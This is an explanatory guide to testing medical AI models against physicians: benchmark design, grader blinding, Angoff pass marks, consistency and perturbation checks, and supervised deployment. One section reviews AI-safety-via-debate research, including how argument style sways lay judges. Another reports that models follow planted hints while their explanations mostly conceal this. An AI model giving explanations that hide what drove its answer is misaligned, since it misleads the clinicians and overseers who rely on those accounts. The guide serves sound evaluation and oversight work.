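Graders should not know which answers came from the model, and removing the names is rarely enough. Models tend to write long answers with headings and complete sentences, while a busy doctor may write "likely viral, safety-net, review 1/52". The evaluator can give the model and the physicians the same template and word limit. She can also ask graders to guess the source of each answer, with "can't tell" as an option. If they often guess correctly, she should check whether the model's lead is smaller on the answers they couldn't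 identify.

### Generalists without their usual resources

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's comparison of AI systems with physicians, which used simulated consultations based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals findings only on request. If the published case doesn't mention a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

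Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted cases from the 56 most recent. They got 19.9% right and ordered tests and visits costing $2,963 per case. Microsoft's system, in which OpenAI's o3 simulates a panel of five doctors, got 79.9% right at a cost of $2,396 per case. A more expensive version got 85.5% right.

An automated judge decided which diagnoses were correct. It agreed well with Microsoft's own physicians, with a kappa of 0.87 on the human answers and 0.70 on the system's. In most of the few disagreements, the judge was too strict, so grading errors can't explain a 60-point gap.

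A more serious problem is that the physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. The rule was reasonable because the cases and their solutions are on the internet, but a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up. Using unpublished cases would have made the rule unnecessary.

The physicians were also all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours of difficult cases, so some may have given up early on those they were struggling with.

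Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the physicians' result a first-order approximation. They also note that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition. The test therefore can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

The best physician got 41% right, so comparing the model with that physician instead of the average one would have changed the headline from "four times as accurate" to "about twice as accurate". Part of that 41% may be luck, because it is the highest of 21 scores. Even so, a hospital deciding where to send its hardest cases would care more about its best diagnosticians than its average ones.

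Nori and colleagues also ask whether the fair comparison is with a single physician or a hospital team. Their most accurate version combined the work of several simulated panels, while each physician worked alone. If five physicians each had an independent 20% chance of finding the diagnosis, the chance that at least one found it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A real team would do worse than 67%, because the same cases are hard for everyone and the team has to recognise which member is right, but it could still do much better than 20%.

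### Second opinions on emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians on six kinds of task. *Science* published the final version in April 2026, without the word "superhuman" in the title. Five tasks used written cases, and the sixth used real patient records from a Boston hospital's emergency department.

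Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) and the models each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, for the 79 patients in the 2024 version.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
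|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients. The published version has 76 patients, and at triage o1 scored 67%, while the two physicians scored 55% and 50%.

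Even at triage, the model led the better physician by only nine patients, and whether that could be chance depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened for 15 patients, the model was right for 12 and the physician for 3, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it happened for 29 patients, the split was 19 to 10, which chance would match or exceed about 14% of the time.

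Buckley and colleagues, whose team includes many of the same researchers, later described o1 as "on par with internal medicine physicians" at all three points. That is more cautious than "superhuman", and two physicians are too few to represent a profession. The description also shows that the physicians used as the baseline for these emergency cases practised internal medicine. Specialists in emergency medicine might have done better at triage, which is part of their daily work.

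The blinding seems to have worked reasonably well. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and identified the source correctly for 14.8%. The other grader's figures were 84.6% and 2.7%. If these are shares of all the lists, the first grader was right about nine times out of ten when he guessed, and the second was usually wrong. Recognising the model's style could have influenced the first grader's marks on only about a sixth of the lists.

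The main criticism is that the physicians and the model did only part of what emergency care involves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". He points out that the task was to give a second opinion from text, while emergency care includes examining the patient, working with a team and taking responsibility for what happens. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, adds that the study doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

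Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often need to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, rather than find the exact diagnosis. They ask for prospective trials, in which researchers would follow patients from the start of their care and see whether the model's advice helps.

### Physicians with web access and unlimited time

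OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical work. The test has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians compared with the model had unlimited time and internet access, which removes the most obvious weakness of Microsoft's comparison.

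| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, using GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) quote the same figures from OpenAI's paper for the physicians and OpenAI's two systems. They also tested their own company's medical system on the 525 conversations and estimated that its score had a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the other scores are about as uncertain, ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over the physicians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead might be. Gemini scored about the same as the physicians.

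The choice of conversations probably didn't favour the models. In about a third of them, physicians were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 43.7 therefore doesn't mean that physicians give poor answers to more than half of ordinary questions.

The scoring is a more likely source of bias. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results suggest that this roughly cancels the advantage of length for a system like theirs. When they cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, the smaller penalty alone would have raised the score by up to 4.7 points, but it rose by only 1.1, so the shorter answers must have met fewer criteria.

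Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47 points, compared with 68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. Length may not be the cause, since questions that invite short answers may also be harder. But if the physicians wrote as briefly as doctors often do to colleagues, they may have lost points for leaving out things a colleague would already know.

The criteria may also favour the way models usually answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that physicians help define a good answer by reviewing examples of models' responses, describing ideal behaviour and identifying failures. People who have just read several models' answers may come to expect the caveats and follow-up questions that models usually include. But they will also write criteria that penalise the mistakes they saw, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI uses the physicians' work to improve ChatGPT as well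 as to test it, so its models have had more practice than the physicians at giving the kind of answer OpenAI wants.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test medical AI, classified all 1,135 criteria. About 13% concerned non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for context, and 28 contradicted the medical guideline the critique compared them with. If all criteria counted equally, a 40-percentage-point advantage on the non-medical ones would account for about 5 points of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over the physicians. The non-medical criteria alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

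The grader was GPT-5.4, which also produced the winning answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade one version of their system, and its score rose from 61.7 to 67.7. Their system runs on Gemini models, so either grader might be biased. On their shorter answers, the two graders' scores conflicted on whether the change had helped. The main results show a fall under Gemini, but a footnote reports a rise. Someone would also need to regrade the physicians' answers to find out whether the grader favoured OpenAI.

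A fairer comparison would give the physicians the same guidance on length and content as the model, and have other physicians choose between the answers without knowing which came from the model. It should also report results for different kinds of work separately. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 newer models, found that the ten highest-ranked models all scored better on patient communication than on clinical decisions in HealthBench Professional. Newer general models have also caught up with the clinical product. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) lists length-adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5.

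### How one condition can change the result

A model's score can depend heavily on what the graders count as correct. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of 143 published cases, but its first choice was right in only 52%. If physicians had to commit to one diagnosis, as in Microsoft's study, their accuracy should be compared with the 52% figure.

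The same study measured reasoning on another 20 cases in two ways. On a scale for how well a doctor documents her reasoning, o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, and attending physicians for 28 of 80. On the second measure, the number of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed at triage, the model was not significantly better than the physicians. The documentation scale partly rewards writing everything down, and the count of cannot-miss diagnoses is closer to what a patient would care about.

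A comparison underrates a model if the physicians see the whole conversation and the model doesn't. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up, such as a request to turn the previous answer into a table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a common testing program gave the model only the last message. Giving their system the whole conversation raised its score by about 6 points, which is more than GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians.

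The comparison also depends on whether the physicians had access to AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, which covers the original 2025 HealthBench, reports that physicians working alone scored lowest, but that physicians who could edit answers from older models improved on them. The same test therefore supports both the claim that AI beats doctors and the claim that doctors improve AI's answers.

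The tools physicians have don't always change the comparison much. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with physicians' scores on five treatment cases from an earlier randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 34%, and those who also had GPT-4 had a median of 41%. The newer o1-preview scored 86%, well ahead of both groups.

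### Setting a pass mark with the Angoff method

Even a fair comparison with the average physician may be the wrong standard. A model that solved 30% of Microsoft's cases would have beaten the physicians but still got 70% wrong. On an easy task that physicians do correctly 99% of the time, a model that scored 98% would do worse than them but might still be good enough to use. An evaluator deciding whether to use a model should therefore set a pass mark.

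Medical examiners often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely competent practitioner is like. For the primary care test, this might be a family doctor they would only just allow to see patients unsupervised. Each expert then estimates the probability that such a doctor would answer each item correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates.

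In the invented example below, three physicians do this for five items.

| Item | Dr Bell | Dr Chen | Dr Diaz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why a healthy adult with a cold doesn't need antibiotics | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Lowers the dose of a diabetes drug for a patient with weak kidneys | 75% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Notices that two drugs on a repeat prescription interact | 80% | 75% | 55% | 70% |
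| Sees that a "normal" creatinine result has doubled since last year | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Sends a patient with back pain and a numb groin to hospital at once | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| **Expected number correct** | **3.95** | **3.45** | **3.10** | **3.5** |

The experts expect a barely competent doctor to get 3.5 of the five items right, so the pass mark is 70%. Each item is marked right or wrong, so a model needs at least four to pass. If a rubric gives several points for an item, the experts estimate how many points the barely competent doctor would get, and the evaluator divides the total of these estimates by the points available to get the pass mark.

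The physicians' totals range from 62% to 79%, so a different panel might have set a noticeably different pass mark. The standard error is the standard deviation of the three totals, 0.43 items, divided by the square root of 3, which is 0.25 items, or about 5 percentage points. To halve the standard error, the evaluator would need about 12 physicians. If a model scores 71% on a longer test with this pass mark, she should treat the result as borderline.

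Experts are not very good at guessing how hard an item is for someone less skilled. After the first round, they should explain their largest disagreements, look at how some practising doctors did on the same items, and estimate again. Dr Diaz may have noticed a difficulty in the kidney case that the others missed. The panel must finish before anyone sees the model's results, or it may adjust the pass mark to get the result it wants.

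As with a licensing exam, a model that passes may still lack abilities that a doctor with the same score would have.

Besides a pass mark, the test needs a limit on severe errors. A model could send the patient with the numb groin home, get the other four items right and pass with 80%. The panel should define a severe error in advance and have graders check every answer for one, because even a routine task, such as writing a letter about a cold, could produce an answer containing a lethal dose. The same graders should count the severe errors in the physicians' answers to show how often competent people make them.

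Suppose the panel decides that a model may miss no more than 1% of emergencies. To be 95% confident that the model meets this limit, the evaluator needs about 300 emergency cases with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. Both numbers are far larger than the thirty cases suggested for the primary care test. A smaller test can still fail a model that misses several emergencies, but it can't show that a model is within the limit.

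The panel may reasonably set a stricter limit for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who misunderstands a warning sign puts her own patients at risk, but a model used in a thousand clinics could make the same mistake in all of them.

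## Checks a non-specialist can run

A non-specialist needs physicians to set an answer key or a pass mark, but she can find some mistakes in a model's answers without any medical knowledge. The checks below are much better at exposing a bad answer than at confirming a good one.

### Asking the same question again

The evaluator asks the model the same question ten times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. She then asks it five more times in different words, keeping all the numbers the same but perhaps reordering the facts or using a patient's language instead of a doctor's. Rewording can accidentally change the medical meaning ("stopped her tablets" could mean that the doctor stopped them or that the patient did), so a physician should check the new versions. The evaluator compares only the decisions in the answers, such as the drug, the dose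 and the urgency.

Ten repetitions are better than five. If a model gives a different answer one time in five, the chance of missing it is 33% with five repetitions and 11% with ten.

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, recommending one dose six times and another dose four times. Unless both doses are acceptable, at least four of the answers are wrong. Likewise, on a test where each question has one right answer, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its answers that match its most common one, averaged across questions. If that average is 85%, the model is right at most 85% of the time. High consistency doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, because a model can give the same wrong dose every time.

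A pass also changes the odds less than a failure does. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on 95% of the questions it understands and 60% of those it gets wrong. An evaluator who was 80% confident in an answer should be about 86% confident after a pass, but only 33% after a failure.

Automated judges have the same weakness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a procedure for screening them without expert grades. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students and report that it exposed cut-off answers and cases where only one of five judges claimed that facts had been invented. But they also cite earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

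### Changing one detail

A non-specialist doesn't know which details of a case should matter, but she can test the ones the model cites in its explanation. If it recommends a low dose because the patient is over 80, she can change the age to 70 and ask again. If the dose stays low, either age did not determine it or some other fact was enough on its own, and she has a specific question for a physician. If the dose changes, the model may still be using the wrong rule, since a model that lowered the dose at 75 instead of 80 would give the same two answers.

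She should also change details that make no medical difference, such as the patient's name or the unit of weight. If the model recommends a different dose when 58 kg becomes 128 pounds, at least one of its answers is wrong.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of this kind on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions. Each question followed three solved examples, all with B as the right answer. When the right answer to the new question wasn't B, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. They clearly passed this test, but they did badly when the misleading cue was a sentence instead of the answer's position.

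### Removing information

If an answer depends on a fact, deleting that fact from the question should change the answer, lower the model's confidence or make the model ask for the missing fact. Afolabi and colleagues had the three models list up to five reasoning steps for each exam question, each supported by a quotation from the question. They then removed the quotations from the question one at a time, which changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

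They take this as a sign that the explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers. That may be so, but exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a physician might also give the same answer with one clue missing. They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is misleading because it compares the rate of improvement among the eight questions ChatGPT first got wrong with the rate of harm among the 92 it got right. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

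Removing information can also show what a whole test measures. If the score hardly falls when most of the case is gone, the test can't be measuring the ability to use what was removed. Buckley and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 the openings of 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A typical case has about 1,080 words, or 1,600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They lengthened the openings by 10 tokens at a time up to 190, and then by 100 at a time up to 1,000. PrecepTron, their automated judge, graded the diagnoses.

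With at most 50 tokens (roughly 40 words), GPT-5 got credit for 21 of 50 cases (42%) when the right diagnosis could be anywhere in a list of ten. It got credit for 7 cases (14%) when the list had three places, and 6 (12%) when only the first choice counted. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, showed the same pattern but needed somewhat more text.

Buckley and colleagues guarded against memorisation by using cases published from 2025 onward, after the cutoff for both models' initial training data, and they consider it an unlikely explanation for the results. GPT-5 could still have learned from earlier cases what kind of disease the journal tends to publish. In one example, the text stopped after "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", and GPT-5's first guess, a rare brain inflammation linked to ovarian tumours, was correct. Nothing in those words points to the brain, so the most plausible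 explanation is that GPT-5 made a good guess about what makes a publishable case.

Generous scoring explains part of the result. A model that lists ten diagnoses has ten chances to be right, and two thirds of the successes disappeared when the list was limited to three. The judge was also sometimes lenient, as in the oesophageal case described earlier, although Buckley and colleagues note that other lists it credited contained the exact diagnosis.

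The paper's explanation is that models match a patient's age, sex and first symptoms to a typical case, which is part of a doctor's skill. Another opening mentioned a 53-year-old man with a weak heart and a bulge at its tip, and GPT-5 listed Chagas disease, an infection that can cause both. The opening was short but contained a good deal of medical information, and GPT-5 needed medical knowledge to use it.

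The same experiment included two sets of cases that had never been on the internet, and the rubrics were a bigger problem there. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four diagnostic cases within 50 tokens. For a tired 63-year-old woman who had pernicious anaemia, it listed an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, but the rubric also rewarded well-organised reasoning. GPT-5 reached the same level on four of five questions about treatment and tests, three of them within 10 tokens, perhaps because the questions revealed the important details.

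These explanations can all be true of different cases. The 42% is mainly a reason to distrust lists of ten. Judging by the 12%, a model can earn a small part of its first-choice score from almost none of the case. No physicians read the same forty words, so nobody knows how well an experienced doctor would have guessed. Buckley and colleagues recommend tests that reveal a case in stages and give credit for revising an earlier answer. A non-specialist can run such a test if a physician supplies a finding that rules out the likely first guess.

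A large fall in the score is only mildly reassuring. It shows that the model needs the missing text, but the model might be using that text to recognise a published case.

### Planting a known error

The evaluator puts a false statement into the question and sees whether the model corrects it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases and the other two models' almost never did, so someone reading only the explanation usually could not have known that the hint was involved.

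An exam hint is artificial, and a model may treat it as an instruction. A mistaken belief in a patient's question is more realistic, and *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tests models on cancer patients' questions that contain such beliefs. The evaluator should write two versions of the question, stating the same false belief in everyday words in one and in medical language in the other. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that popular chatbots often fail to recognise false health claims in confident, medical-sounding language.

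A non-specialist can include statements she knows to be true or false in her questions and see whether the model disputes only the false ones. A model that accepts a false statement may repeat a user's mistake back to them as advice. Half the statements should be true, because a model that rejects the false ones may object to everything. Even a model that handles both kinds correctly may miss subtler errors, and a non-specialist can only plant errors she knows about.

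### Checking sources, arithmetic and confidence

To check a citation, the evaluator confirms that the source exists and looks for the passage that supports the claim. She also checks whether the source is current and concerns the same kind of patient. An invented source is a good reason to distrust the answer's other citations, but a real source may still be wrong or unrepresentative. For example, a slide presentation supported the disputed answer about medicine ampules in Humanity's Last Exam.

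She checks the arithmetic by copying every figure into a spreadsheet and recalculating the results, including unit conversions. A misplaced decimal point in a dose can be a severe error, and finding it takes no medical training. But correct arithmetic doesn't show that the inputs or the formula were right. In the warehouse task, the finance director subtracted correctly but used the wrong number of orders.

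Checking a model's confidence requires questions with known outcomes, such as the gold items used to vet graders. The evaluator has the model attach a probability to each answer, then groups the answers by that probability. Of 20 answers given a 90% probability, about 18 should be right. If the 90% figure were accurate, 15 or fewer would be right only about 4% of the time, so a score that low suggests overconfidence. Good calibration doesn't show expertise, because a model could be perfectly calibrated by answering yes-or-no questions at random and always giving a probability of 50%.

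### Having someone attack the answer

A second physician, or another model, can look for the strongest objection to an answer. The physician should write her own answer before seeing the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool's help. Experienced primary care physicians mostly resisted the tool's mistakes, but they deferred to it more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses.

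Planted errors can show how thorough a search for errors was. Suppose the evaluator adds ten errors to a long report, and a physician finds eight of them along with four real ones. If real and planted errors are equally easy to find, she has found about 80% of the real ones too. The report then had about five real errors, and about one remains.

A second model is cheaper than a human critic but may share the first model's mistakes. It may also miss contradictions that require following the logic of a case. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), models often missed subtle inconsistencies in clinical notes that physicians consistently flagged, such as a treatment that didn't fit earlier measurements of the patient's circulation.

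*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that pressure to agree can also suppress a correct minority in a group of models. The paper adds that a group uses much more computing than a single model. With equal computing, debate may have only a small advantage over asking one model many times and taking its most common answer.

If the attack produces a serious objection that the model can't respond to, the evaluator should not use the model's original answer. If the model does respond, she has to decide whether the objection or the reply is right, and people without training are not very good at that.

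### How well lay people judge medical answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports a study in which 300 people rated medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate answers about the same.

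Afolabi and colleagues found a similar weakness in a much smaller comparison. Five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers, while the lay people gave all three models similarly good ratings. The lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Ten people, half of them still at university, are too few to represent patients in general, but the result is a reason not to treat clarity as a sign of accuracy.

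In the study of skin conditions, lay people given fluent explanations became about 13% more accurate in their diagnoses when the AI was right and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, lay people would do worse overall with an AI that was right less than about 62% of the time. An evaluator usually doesn't know how often the model is right, so she or a physician should record a view of the answer before reading the explanation.

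### Whether debate helps the judge

Goldman suggested that a novice could learn something from watching two experts argue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version for AI, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and in 2024 debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same situation. But other work from 2024 found that when the judge had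 the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Most specialist work falls somewhere between these conditions, since a non-specialist can, for example, read a patient's file but can't interpret it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 rather than on reading tests. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The adviser reduced accuracy most when it argued against what people already believed. In those cases, accuracy among participants who accepted the scientific consensus fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

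Carro and colleagues tested debate on 10 unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

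Debate corrected some false beliefs, which is encouraging, but final accuracy was still too low to call people reliable judges of the subject. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

Combining several people's votes worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by each person's confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8% before. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results. Confidence was also informative, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An evaluator who has to rely on lay judges should therefore have several of them read the debate separately, vote and state their confidence.

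Replacing human judges with an automated judge is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered a small open model's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

Debate also leaves judges open to the influence of style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of argument moved 369 lay judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

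### One medical answer, check by check

In this invented example, a family doctor asks a model which dose of apixaban to prescribe for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. According to her file, she weighs 58 kg, her creatinine is 100 micromoles per litre, and she has had a mechanical heart valve since 2014.

The model recommends 2.5 mg twice a day instead of the usual 5 mg. Its stated reason is that patients need the lower dose if they meet two of three criteria: being at least 80, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine of 133 or more. She meets the first two. The model also estimates her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, at 35 millilitres a minute. It cites the official prescribing information and gives its confidence as 95%.

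| Check | What the evaluator does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword | Asks ten times, then five times in other words | The dose is 2.5 mg every time |
| Change a detail that should matter | Raises the weight to 68 kg, so that only the age criterion applies | The dose changes to 5 mg |
| Change a detail that should not matter | Gives the weight as 128 pounds | The dose stays at 2.5 mg |
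| Remove information | Deletes the weight | The model asks for it |
| Plant an error | Adds that patients over 80 need a higher dose | The model corrects the claim |
| Open the source | Finds the section on doses | It lists the same three criteria |
| Recompute | Calculates (140 − 82) × 58 × 1.04 ÷ 100, the standard formula for women | The result is 35 |
| Compare confidence with results | Looks up 40 settled dosing questions on which the model was about 95% confident | It got 37 right, close to the expected 38 |
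| Have an expert attack it | Gives a physician the file, and then the model's answer | She objects that the patient should not take apixaban at all |

The dose is correct for apixaban, but apixaban is the wrong drug for this patient. Its prescribing information doesn't recommend it for people with mechanical heart valves, who usually take warfarin instead. The doctor's question assumed that apixaban was suitable, and the model accepted that assumption in all fifteen answers.

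None of the evaluator's own checks involved the valve. She could have deleted the valve from the patient's file and seen that the answer stayed the same, but without medical knowledge she would probably have taken that as a good sign. Her one chance to find the mistake herself was in the document she opened to check the dose, which contains the warning about heart valves. She should have searched that document for every condition and drug in the patient's file, as well as reading the passage the model cited.

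## Testing in real use before relying on the model

An organisation can put a model that has passed all these tests on probation, much as a hospital supervises a newly qualified doctor. At first the model runs in the background while professionals work, and nobody acts on its answers. Then professionals use the answers but check each one. Finally, a controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't.

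### Why test scores and results in use diverge

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical situations. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Everyone then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and where to seek care. The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models.

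| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In one study, people with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at choosing where to go for care. One of the researchers, a GP, explains why in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Some users left out important details, and the chatbots misinterpreted other details. Often a chatbot mentioned the right condition, but the user didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the end of the conversation.

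Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply those facts in 70% of conversations, and they pick out the right suggestion half the time. With these invented figures, users end up with the right answer in 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 33%, of conversations. A perfect model would raise this only to 35%. A medical exam measures only the 95%, so better exam scores may make almost no difference to users.

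The participants were imagining symptoms, and people who are really ill may describe theirs more carefully. The chatbots are also old now, although the GP writes that studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain. The trial is still a good reason to test a model with the people who will use it, because a physician would have given the chatbots better information and recognised the right diagnosis in a list.

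### Silent running beside the professional

In silent running, or shadow mode, the model receives the same live cases as the professionals, but they don't see its answers. The evaluator compares the two sets of decisions afterwards. When they differ, the professional may be wrong, so another professional should judge the disagreements without knowing which decision was the model's.

*The silent trial* describes testing a model on live patients. The model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On earlier data it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without it 90% of the time. On live patients the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the image format and the share of left and right kidneys affected had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between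 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

That model read images, but a language model can fail in a similar way if a clinic's laboratory reports creatinine in a different unit from the test cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent stage to check how often data are missing, how long the model takes to respond, and how often it is used on patients it wasn't built for. A non-specialist can measure the first two herself.

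Before silent running starts, someone has to decide what happens if the model flags an emergency that the professional has missed. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the software recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs for a young adult with chest pain, but the clinician could not see its warnings, and the patient later died. The evaluator could have the most serious alerts sent immediately to a doctor outside the comparison, and record each time that doctor intervenes.

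### Supervised use

At the next stage, a professional sees the model's answer and decides what to do with it. Google tested AMIE, its system for taking medical histories, this way at a Boston clinic. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, 98 patients talked to AMIE before an urgent appointment, and none of the conversations had to be stopped for safety. Supervisors flagged one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases.

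Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that a doctor watched every conversation live and that the clinic had already excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric problems. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, though AMIE did not have complete medical records and could not examine patients. These results are encouraging for a supervised system, but they don't show that AMIE would be safe without a doctor watching.

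Supervision also works only if the supervisors notice mistakes. An earlier version of Penda's software, introduced in 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used it. The physicians judged that the software had given potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), with a major safety concern in 37. Clinicians had at least partly adopted that advice in 67 of the 115. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

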